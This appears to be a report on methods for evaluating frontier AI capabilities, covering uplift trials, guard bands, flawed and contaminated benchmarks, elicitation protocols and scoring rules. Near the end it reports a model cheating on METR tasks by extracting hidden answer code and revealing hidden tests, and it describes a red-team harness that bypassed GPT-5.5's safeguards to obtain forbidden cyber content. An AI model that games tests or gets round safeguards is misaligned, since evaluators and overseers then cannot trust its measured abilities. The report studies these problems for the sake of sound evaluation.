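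The threshold for AI research contains a number, but it is still the hardest one for outsiders to check. Testing for a "twofold" acceleration requires a measure of progress, an earlier rate to compare with, and an estimate of how fast research would have gone without the AI. Anthropic holds most of that information. The word "sustained" adds a delay, because no test before a model's release can show that an acceleration will last. If Anthropic published its measure and the data behind it, outsiders could check the calculation but would still depend on the company for the inputs.

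An evaluator can often make a vague threshold testable by writing a narrower version beside it. For CB-1, the narrower version might be "people with an undergraduate science degree complete five named laboratory tasks at least twice as often with the model as with internet search". An outsider can run this test and get an answer, but the narrower version loses some of the original meaning, so the evaluator has to argue that the result bears on the original threshold.

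### Testing uplift directly

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. Each group had about 77 people. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

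The trial makes a very large effect on completing the whole sequence unlikely, such as a rise from 6.6% to 20%, but it can't distinguish no effect from a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, which would be a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

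The models matter as much as the sample. Astra appeared more than a year after the mid-2025 models in the trial, so the result can't rule out uplift from it. Repeating the trial for every release would be expensive and take longer than many release schedules allow. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running uplift studies periodically to learn about the general level of risk, and applying the findings to representative models. It also identifies a bias in the other direction. A trial gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to obtain for themselves, so large uplift in a trial may overstate the effect outside it.

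The US government is drafting guidance on such tests. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI, its AI testing centre at NIST, requested comments on the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801, 2026), in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

Guidance on uplift must require evaluators to state in advance the smallest effect that would matter and to recruit enough people to detect it. Otherwise a developer could keep a model below a threshold like CB-1 by running trials too small to detect uplift. A result of "no significant difference" should count as ruling out meaningful uplift only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the smallest uplift that would matter.

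### A margin for error

Benchmarks present the same difficulty, and metrologists have a rule for it. JCGM 106 (2012), a guide to conformity assessment, explains how to decide whether something meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. Suppose the law permits at most 50 milligrams of a substance per litre of water and the instrument has an error of a few milligrams. A laboratory that passes every sample reading 49.9 will pass many that are over the limit. The laboratory can protect the public by accepting only samples that read below a stricter value. The gap between the legal limit and this stricter value is a *guard band*.

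For an AI benchmark, the limit is the cut-off for the dangerous level. Say the cut-off is 50% and a model answers 88 of 200 items correctly, a score of 44%. The standard error, which expresses how far the score might be off because the evaluator used these 200 items and not others like them, is 3.5 points. The evaluator wants to be 95% confident before reporting that the model is below the cut-off. Only errors in one direction matter here, so the multiplier is 1.645:

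guard band = 1.645 × 3.5 ≈ 5.8 points

upper bound = 44 + 5.8 = 49.8%

The upper bound is just under 50%, so the conclusion is "below" if sampling error is the only uncertainty considered. One more correct answer would have raised the upper bound to 50.3% and left the result undecided.

Weak elicitation adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. The evaluator may have used poor prompts or too small a budget, and someone with more time might get a higher score from the model. If the evaluator adds 5 points to allow for this, the upper bound becomes 54.8% and the test no longer rules the capability out. Ruling the capability in needs no such allowance, because weak elicitation normally lowers a score.

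| Allowance for weak elicitation | "Below" if the score is at most | "Reached" if the score is at least | Verdict on 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.2% | 55.8% | below |
| 5 points | 39.2% | 55.8% | undecided |

Quadrupling the number of benchmark items would halve the sampling part of the margin but leave the 5-point allowance unchanged. With that allowance, the evaluator would need about 6,700 items to report "below" for a model that scores 44%. Better elicitation would justify a smaller allowance and is usually cheaper than adding items.

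The size of the allowance is again a judgement, though evidence can inform it. Counting refusals as correct raised Astra's scores on the four biology tests by between 4 and 27 points, so an allowance of 5 points for everything that might hold a model back is not excessive. The Frontier Model Forum recommends either "buffer room" for techniques that improve after release or an expiry date on the result. With an expiry date, nobody needs to guess how fast techniques will improve, but it works only if someone repeats the test when the date arrives.

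The rule gives a similarly close result for Astra's score on published protocols, the only one of the four biology tests where it stayed below the cut-off. The adjusted score was 45.4% on 108 questions, with a standard error of up to 4.8 points. That puts the upper bound at about 53%, compared with a cut-off of 54%. Allowing a single point for any weakness other than refusals would leave the result undecided, and the cut-off itself comes from only 19 scientists.

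A guard band shifts errors rather than removing them. Fewer dangerous models will pass as safe, but more harmless ones will be left undecided, which brings delay and expense. Most people would accept that trade-off when the risk is mass-casualty weapons. A developer who advertises that a model has *reached* some useful level should apply the margin on the other side and claim success only when the lower bound is above the cut-off. A standard can set the formula and confidence level for everyone, while the evaluator states and justifies the allowance.

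### Thresholds kept secret

Any reader can redo this arithmetic if the cut-off is published, but the US government has chosen a classified cut-off for cyber capability. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Models that meet the secret threshold become "covered frontier models". Developers who take part in the voluntary scheme are asked to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected "trusted partners". Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the framework without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date.

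The usual security reasons for withholding harmful test material apply here, and a realistic test may also contain methods that intelligence agencies use themselves. The cut-off is also sensitive, because publishing it would reveal to other governments what level of attack the United States considers hard to defend against and would let a developer tune a model to score just below it.

Even given these reasons, someone still needs to check the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch an error. A badly chosen test could miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and outsiders would hear nothing in either case. They also could not tell whether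 a change in the number of covered models came from better models or from a lower cut-off.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff. They do not depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on their government sponsors, in many cases the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to catch technical mistakes than to resist pressure from those sponsors.

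The government could also publish more without giving away the test. It could describe the threshold in words, list the kinds of system attacked, state the rule for handling uncertainty and give the date of the last change, all without revealing an exploit. If the agencies gave the cut-off to an outside body before each round of testing, that body could later confirm that nobody had changed it after seeing the scores.

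## Choosing and maintaining the benchmark

A cut-off of 50% is of little use if a fifth of the benchmark's answers are wrong or its questions were in the model's training data. Before running any test, the evaluator should check whether the benchmark measures what is being claimed, whether its difficulty suits the model, whether its items are correct, whether the model could have been exposed to them, and who controls the benchmark. It helps to follow that order, because there is no need to audit the answers to questions that are irrelevant to the claim.

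### Fit with the claim

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the question of fit in two for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Suppose a test is meant to show whether a model can gain administrator control of a simulated office network. The test lacks task validity if someone left the administrator's password in a file on the first machine. It lacks outcome validity if the scoring program searches the agent's final message for the word "administrator" and never checks the account.

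τ-bench tests agents on customer service, and 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring program passes any agent that leaves the booking records unchanged on these tasks, so an agent that returns empty responses scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Such an agent costs almost nothing to run, and every evaluator should try one before testing a real model.

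Even a sound benchmark may support only a narrow claim. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems that mostly give a model what drug researchers knew at some point in a past project and require it to explain or predict their results. OpenAI cautioned that the scores do not establish whether models can discover drugs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). The models had one attempt at each answer, without tools or new experiments.

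### Difficulty in range

If every model answers an item correctly, or none does, the item cannot separate them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts this in numbers. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The information that the item provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. At P = 0.95 the item provides about a fifth of that maximum, and at P = 0.99 about 4%.

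*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to tests of biological knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of hard ones still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in those hard tasks, which in theory matter most for real-world risk. A total score can therefore barely change while performance on the most worrying tasks improves a lot.

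The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reached the upper limit of its own question sets in April 2026, when a pre-release model outscored every human expert on them. A score that high cannot rule out a capability. SecureBio's tests of agents on longer tasks were less conclusive.

Evaluators should look at a benchmark's component scores as well as its total. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the credit on MedChemBench, but Infobae reported that it scored 95.4% on reconstructing molecules and only about 50% on choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties. The benchmark can therefore still measure large improvements on the last two tasks, but only small ones on the first.

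### Errors in the items

Expert review does not guarantee correct items. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an older benchmark, which gives a model a bug report from a public software project and uses hidden tests to check whether its fix works. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems in a new audit were flawed.

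The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, and a problem with an unfair test is likely to be in that group. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share is probably higher, since the audit left out the other 362.

At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. Of the 82 flawed problems, 49 had tests that checked for details the task did not require. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another 26 had tests for features that the description left out, and seven had other faults.

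The audit was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient. If a wrong fix passes, o3 appears to solve the problem every time, and the problem never enters the sample. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix.

OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also adopted it for its public dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter had examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of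 the public tasks are broken lies between these two results. It covers the whole public set but leaves out any flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

An independent audit gives some support to this estimate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures also include tasks whose tests are too lenient. Excluding those tasks lowers the figures to about 23% for the agents and 25% for the engineers, close to the top of the audit's range.

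FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that its AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review followed, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

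| Benchmark | Items | Items chosen for close review | Flawed items | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | the 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | AI-assisted review of the benchmark, then human review | 147 | 42% |

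Epoch AI noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the FrontierMath corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. The errors therefore mattered little to someone who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics. They matter more when a model is judged against a fixed cut-off such as 50%, because wrong answer keys could keep its score below the cut-off when its real performance is above it. If the benchmark measures a dangerous capability, the model would then look safer than it is.

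An evaluator who needs an error rate should review the items that models fail and add a random sample of the rest. Suppose OpenAI had also examined 100 random problems from the 362 it left out and found five flawed. That would suggest about 18 flawed problems among the 362. Adding the 82 already found would give an estimate of 100 flawed problems in the 500-problem benchmark, or 20%.

### A checklist for agent benchmarks

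Benchmarks for agents can also have flaws in their tools, simulated environment and scoring program. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and wrote the three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

Under the part on task validity, developers should specify tool versions, clear leftover data between tasks, prevent the agent from accessing the answers and freeze the environment at release. They should also provide an automatic solver that completes each task, as evidence that the task is possible. The checks on outcome validity depend on the scoring method. A program that searches for the right phrase must reject answers that negate the phrase or list every possibility. If another AI model does the marking, developers need evidence that it agrees with human markers. The part on reporting covers known flaws, their effect on scores, statistical uncertainty and comparison with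 simple baselines.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They then measured how far some of the flaws could shift a score. Separately, they used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | passes an agent that does nothing on impossible tasks and copies out the whole database on others | up to 40 points too high |
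| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | the agent can overwrite the test files | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | the scoring ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | live websites changed and broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low on those 46 tasks |
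| CVE-Bench (web attacks) | the scoring looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high |

Some errors inflate agent scores and others deflate them, so a general discount would not correct them. The best evidence that the checklist is useful is the CVE-Bench repair, which cybersecurity experts confirmed cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

The checklist is more useful to evaluators as a list of experiments to run than as a grade. It awards one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, so a flaw that allows a perfect score without any work lowers the grade no more than a missing baseline does. Evaluators should run the experiments on the version they plan to use, because the published figures describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025.

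### Contamination

Contamination means that test items or their solutions were in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out. SWE-bench Verified was exposed to contamination because both the benchmark and the software projects behind it are public.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the task's software project, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

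OpenAI then tested for recall systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, using different prompts and tactics. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the responses contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact line of code that fixed one bug when given only the task's identification code.

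Recall of this kind proves that a model was exposed to an item, but a model that cannot recite an item may still have trained on it and benefited. The method also does not measure how many points the exposure added. To estimate that, an evaluator can compare scores on old items with scores on new ones of similar difficulty. OpenAI's test of Astra on recently disclosed browser flaws used the same idea. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the old and new items match in difficulty, which is hard to establish for problems that few people can solve.

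Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Measures to prevent this belong in the evaluation protocol.

The easiest protection against contamination is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen a file that contained it. The string does not help if a developer skips the filtering or someone copies the questions without it. It also could not have protected SWE-bench Verified's solutions, because the projects they came from do not contain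 it.

New questions protect a benchmark from contamination for a while. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, uses only papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. A model whose training data ends later may have been trained on those papers, so Scale AI has to keep writing new questions, and each batch may be harder or easier than the last. Epoch AI goes further with a set of mathematical problems that nobody has solved. According to *About FrontierMath*, it retires each problem once a person or an AI solves it. No solution can leak, but some of the problems may be impossible, and Epoch AI does not report a percentage score.

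Private test items are never published, but benchmark writers cannot take them from existing public material. OpenAI says that having experts write items privately is resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Items also become less private with use, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions to the developer and trusting it not to keep them.

In a sequestered test, a neutral host keeps the questions and developers bring their models to it. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. NIST publishes each model's name and score, with the dataset, the task, the metric and a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests: controlling quantum dots (641 trials), checking variants in the human genome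 (10,000) and recognising public-safety events in images (3,000).

Sequestration requires more of developers, who have to trust the host with their models. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information, the US government's label for sensitive material that is not secret. The programme also has limited capacity and accepts very few additional tests and models in its first phase. None of the three tests concerns a dangerous capability. NIST also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, so a good score on genome variants is little evidence of how a model will do on other work in biology.

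### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping items private gives more power to whoever controls them. Readers need to know who paid for the benchmark, whose models it ranks, who has seen the items and who can change them. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. That does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but anyone comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's should know about this.

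Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes, with the US government's CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that experts curated the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. The company keeps the data private so that models cannot train on it. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said this was key to trusting the results.

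Secrecy makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Experts had vetted SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath too. If some of DualChem's answer keys are wrong, they may account for part of the 33% of questions that the best models missed, and the public has no way to tell. Scale also wanted to study how much a novice gains from a model, but accuracy on 600 questions is at best indirect evidence of that.

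Zhu and colleagues encourage benchmark developers to publish their data and prevent contamination. Questions about dangerous chemistry cannot be published in full, but checking a small random sample can still reveal errors. If 5% of DualChem's questions were wrong, 60 questions chosen at random would include at least one wrong one about 95% of the time. At FrontierMath's original error rate of 42%, even 12 random problems would almost certainly have revealed errors, provided the reviewers could recognise them.

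Independent chemists could examine those 60 questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the number of errors and their effect on scores. Each reader adds some risk of a leak, but 60 questions are only a tenth of the set, and the owner could replace them afterwards. For harmless subjects, it is usually better to publish the questions and plan to replace them, because many more people can then find mistakes. A standard should allow secrecy where the subject or the test requires it, but only if someone independent of the owner has checked a random sample.

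### Corrections, versions and retirement

Finding an error helps only if the maintainer acts on it. The person who audited SWE-Bench Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and received no reply. A standard should therefore require a named maintainer, a public address for error reports and a deadline for answering them.

Any change to an item, an answer key or the scoring program should produce a new version number, and every published score should include that number. The change log should have enough detail for readers to judge the effect of each change. For example, an entry might read: "Version 1.3, 4 March. Item 217: answer corrected from 12 to 14 after an outside report. Three of nine earlier models gain a point." The maintainer of a private benchmark can leave out the answers and publish the rest of the entry. Epoch AI did much of this with FrontierMath. It numbered the new version,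 counted the corrections and removals, and kept the old version available, which also helps anyone comparing scores across versions later.

Corrections can introduce new errors, and automatic checking does not remove every source of error. For a newer set of 68 open problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which software can check a mathematical proof. The software would accept a correct proof of a wrongly stated problem. Epoch AI had AI write 18 of the 68 problem statements in Lean, and acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* that errors may remain.

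A benchmark eventually stops separating the leading models. The top three scores on MedChemBench are 84.5%, 83.3% and 82.0%, and with 99 problems, each gap is only about one problem. The total score is already a poor way to rank those three models, although the task of choosing compounds may still separate them. On the corrected FrontierMath, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the ordinary tiers and 88% on the 43 problems that Epoch AI had classed as exceptionally difficult. That left about five of the hard problems on which a better model could improve.

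A benchmark should be retired from one use at a time. If the leading models outscore every expert on a biology test, the test cannot rule out a dangerous capability in those models, but it may still rule one out in a small model that scores far below the experts. The maintainer should state in advance what would end each use, such as the best models differing by less than the uncertainty in their scores, evidence of widespread contamination, or an error rate above a fixed limit. Removing only the easy items can keep a benchmark useful for longer, but the remaining set is harder and needs a new version number.

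The replacement needs the same checks before anyone relies on it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI's engineers were right that about a quarter of the tasks had unfair tests or misleading descriptions, a model working only from the task descriptions should have had difficulty scoring much above 75%.

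## Writing the protocol

A model can get different scores on the same benchmark even when the items are correct and unseen, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize switched harnesses. Before the reported run begins, the protocol therefore has to fix every choice that could change the score. Most of the settings below appear in guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science or in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Budgets are usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate.

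| Setting | What to write down | Why it changes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provider | snapshot, company running it, context length | an update changes the model, and providers may run the same model differently |
| Prompt | full text, including what the task forbids | a model that misreads the task fails work it could have done |
| Harness | name, version, memory handling, retries | an agent that loses track of earlier steps fails long tasks |
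| Tools and internet | each tool and version, and which sites are in reach | tools add abilities, and the internet may contain the answers |
| Reasoning effort and sampling | effort level, and temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) | more reasoning usually helps, at a higher cost |
| Budget | tokens, turns, time and money per attempt | a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first |
| Attempts | number per item, and how they combine into a score | more attempts give more chances of a lucky success |
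| Safeguards | on, reduced or off, with any attempts to bypass them | a refusal can look like inability |
| Grader | program, AI model or person, with version and marking guide | a lenient grader raises every score |

Evaluators can easily overlook the provider. Several companies may offer the same model, and one may have shortened its context (the amount of text it can take in at once) or stored its numbers at lower precision. The Network suggests running a few items first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. The evaluator should investigate any large gap before paying for the full run.

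The rule for combining attempts can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, each independent of the others. Its average score is 20%. If one success in five attempts is enough, its score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If at least three of the five must succeed, its score is 6%. The one-success rule suits a claim about an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked. The average and the three-success rule are more useful to a customer who needs dependable work.

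The protocol needs to state precisely what "off" means for safeguards. In May 2026, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) reported that developers often give it models whose safeguards they have "reduced or removed". A model with reduced safeguards may still refuse some tasks, so the evaluator has to count the remaining refusals.

### Elicitation as an experiment

Evaluators find good settings through elicitation, which means bringing out the performance a model is capable of. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as an experiment, with a baseline, a chosen method of analysis and a small pilot. An evaluator might start with a plain prompt and a command line, then add a note-taking tool and run both versions on the same items. The tool stays if it improves the score by more than chance would explain. AISI researchers also record the changes that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat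 them. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 items, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each item with any of the prompts. Chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, and 8 points of that are luck. With 100 prompts, the best score would be about 62%. On new items, the winning prompt would average 50%.

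The remedy is to choose the settings on some items and measure the final score on others. The Network calls a failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for reading the model's answers and finding obvious faults;
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and other settings;
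- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which the evaluator leaves unseen until tuning is over and uses once, for the reported score.

Items that closely resemble each other should go into the same set. If a tuning task and a final task involve the same software flaw, the evaluator can still tune the harness to the answer.

The percentages are only a starting point, and following them on a small benchmark can make the final score much less precise. In the earlier guard-band example, a score of 44% on 200 items put the upper bound just below the 50% cut-off. If the evaluator keeps only 50 of those items for the final score, the standard error doubles to 7 points and the upper bound rises to 55.5%, so the same score no longer rules out a true score above the cut-off. The Network notes that the number of tuning items matters more than their share. With 2,000 items, an evaluator could tune on 200 and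 keep nearly all the rest for the final score. With only 200, it may be better to tune on a different benchmark of the same skill.

Some failures remain after tuning, and they don't all count against the model. A harness bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR (2024), in example guidelines for testing agents, calls such failures spurious because a small fix would remove them on almost any task. It lets the evaluator correct them even in the final run, either by fixing the fault and rerunning the attempt or by counting the attempt as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure is real. The evaluator may use the tuning items to work on that weakness but must count the failure in the final score.

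Correcting failures raises the score, which is cautious when the purpose is to rule out a capability. When the purpose is to compare models, correcting failures is fair only if every model's failures get the same attention. METR warns reviewers that a tuning score far above the final score suggests that the evaluator fitted the settings to particular tasks, and that a score that falls after reruns suggests that someone is trying to make the model look weak. METR described its failure categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation, but the rule that evaluators must sort failures by written criteria doesn't depend on those exact categories.

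### How much the model may spend

AISI and the security company Irregular tested how much evaluations with low budgets underestimate agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI let agents spend up to 50 million tokens on each attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with a limit of 10 million. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. The samples were large enough to show that budget matters but too small to give precise success rates.

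Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 5 to 10 million but took five times as many extra tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no plateau, in seven models attacking two simulated networks. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%.

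AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The best models' horizon at 80% success was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Progress also appeared faster at the higher budget, where the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper.

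Larger token budgets do not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A standard therefore shouldn't set one token limit for all subjects. It could require evaluators to test at least three budgets, such as 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens, and plot the score at each. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator must report it as a lower bound.

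AISI's average cost at the 50-million-token limit was about $10 per run, and the highest was below $60. At that average, a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000, which is affordable for a government institute but harder for a university group. Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as larger budgets produce successes, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that fail anyway.

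If the question is what a task costs, the evaluator can reasonably stop at the lowest point on that curve. To rule out a danger, the evaluator should set the budget to match what the actor named in the claim could spend, because an attacker may be willing to pay far more than the most economical price.

### The same settings or the best settings

An evaluator comparing models has to decide whether to test them all under the same settings or each under the settings that suit it best. Using the same settings supports a claim such as "model A does better than model B in this harness with this budget", while using each model's best settings supports a claim about what that model can do.

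AISI's cyber tests show that identical settings can hide differences between models. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that results stayed comparable, though it acknowledged that the limit held models back. This is reasonable for a chart of progress over several years, because readers know that the limit did not change. But the gap between newer and older models widens as the token budget grows, so the comparison holds only for that budget. Models given the same number of tokens can also differ in cost, for example if one model's tokens cost three times as much.

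A shared harness can favour one of the models too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness used compaction, so a shared harness without that feature would understate its ability. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible common harness for coding agents. Codex is a natural baseline for OpenAI's models, since customers use them that way, but a competitor could reasonably object if it were the only harness in a comparison. OpenAI's playbook also allows a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance, which is fairer. The evaluator can test each model in every harness on the tuning items, then use that model's best harness for the final run.

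Claims about safeguards need to be tested under the settings most favorable to the attacker. In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, specialists built a custom harness that inserted a safeguard bypass into the conversation and preserved it across turns. With this harness, the model produced forbidden cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts could have supported a claim only about attackers who try nothing more elaborate.

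A standard may need to require both kinds of run, because the same report often has to serve buyers choosing between models and regulators asking whether a model is dangerous. The two scores together also show how much of a model's performance depends on its harness. Evaluators can skip the second run if a model already exceeds a danger cut-off under the shared settings, because better settings will not change the decision. They need it when the shared score is below the cut-off and they want to report that the model lacks the capability.

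### Deciding what counts as success

In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same set of attempts. The time horizon is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code to reveal the hidden tests.

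| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest estimate is more than 23 times the smallest. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why that interval is so wide. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives 11.3 hours, but METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The effect was smaller for the earlier GPT-5.4, whose horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped crediting successes achieved by cheating.

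The evaluator has to set this rule, like the cut-off, before seeing the results. Counting cheating as failure is the best default for the headline score, because a model that cheated has not shown that it can do the task. This default can still understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. An evaluator who needs to rule out a capability should remove the shortcut and repeat the attempt, or report the result as undecided if that is impossible.

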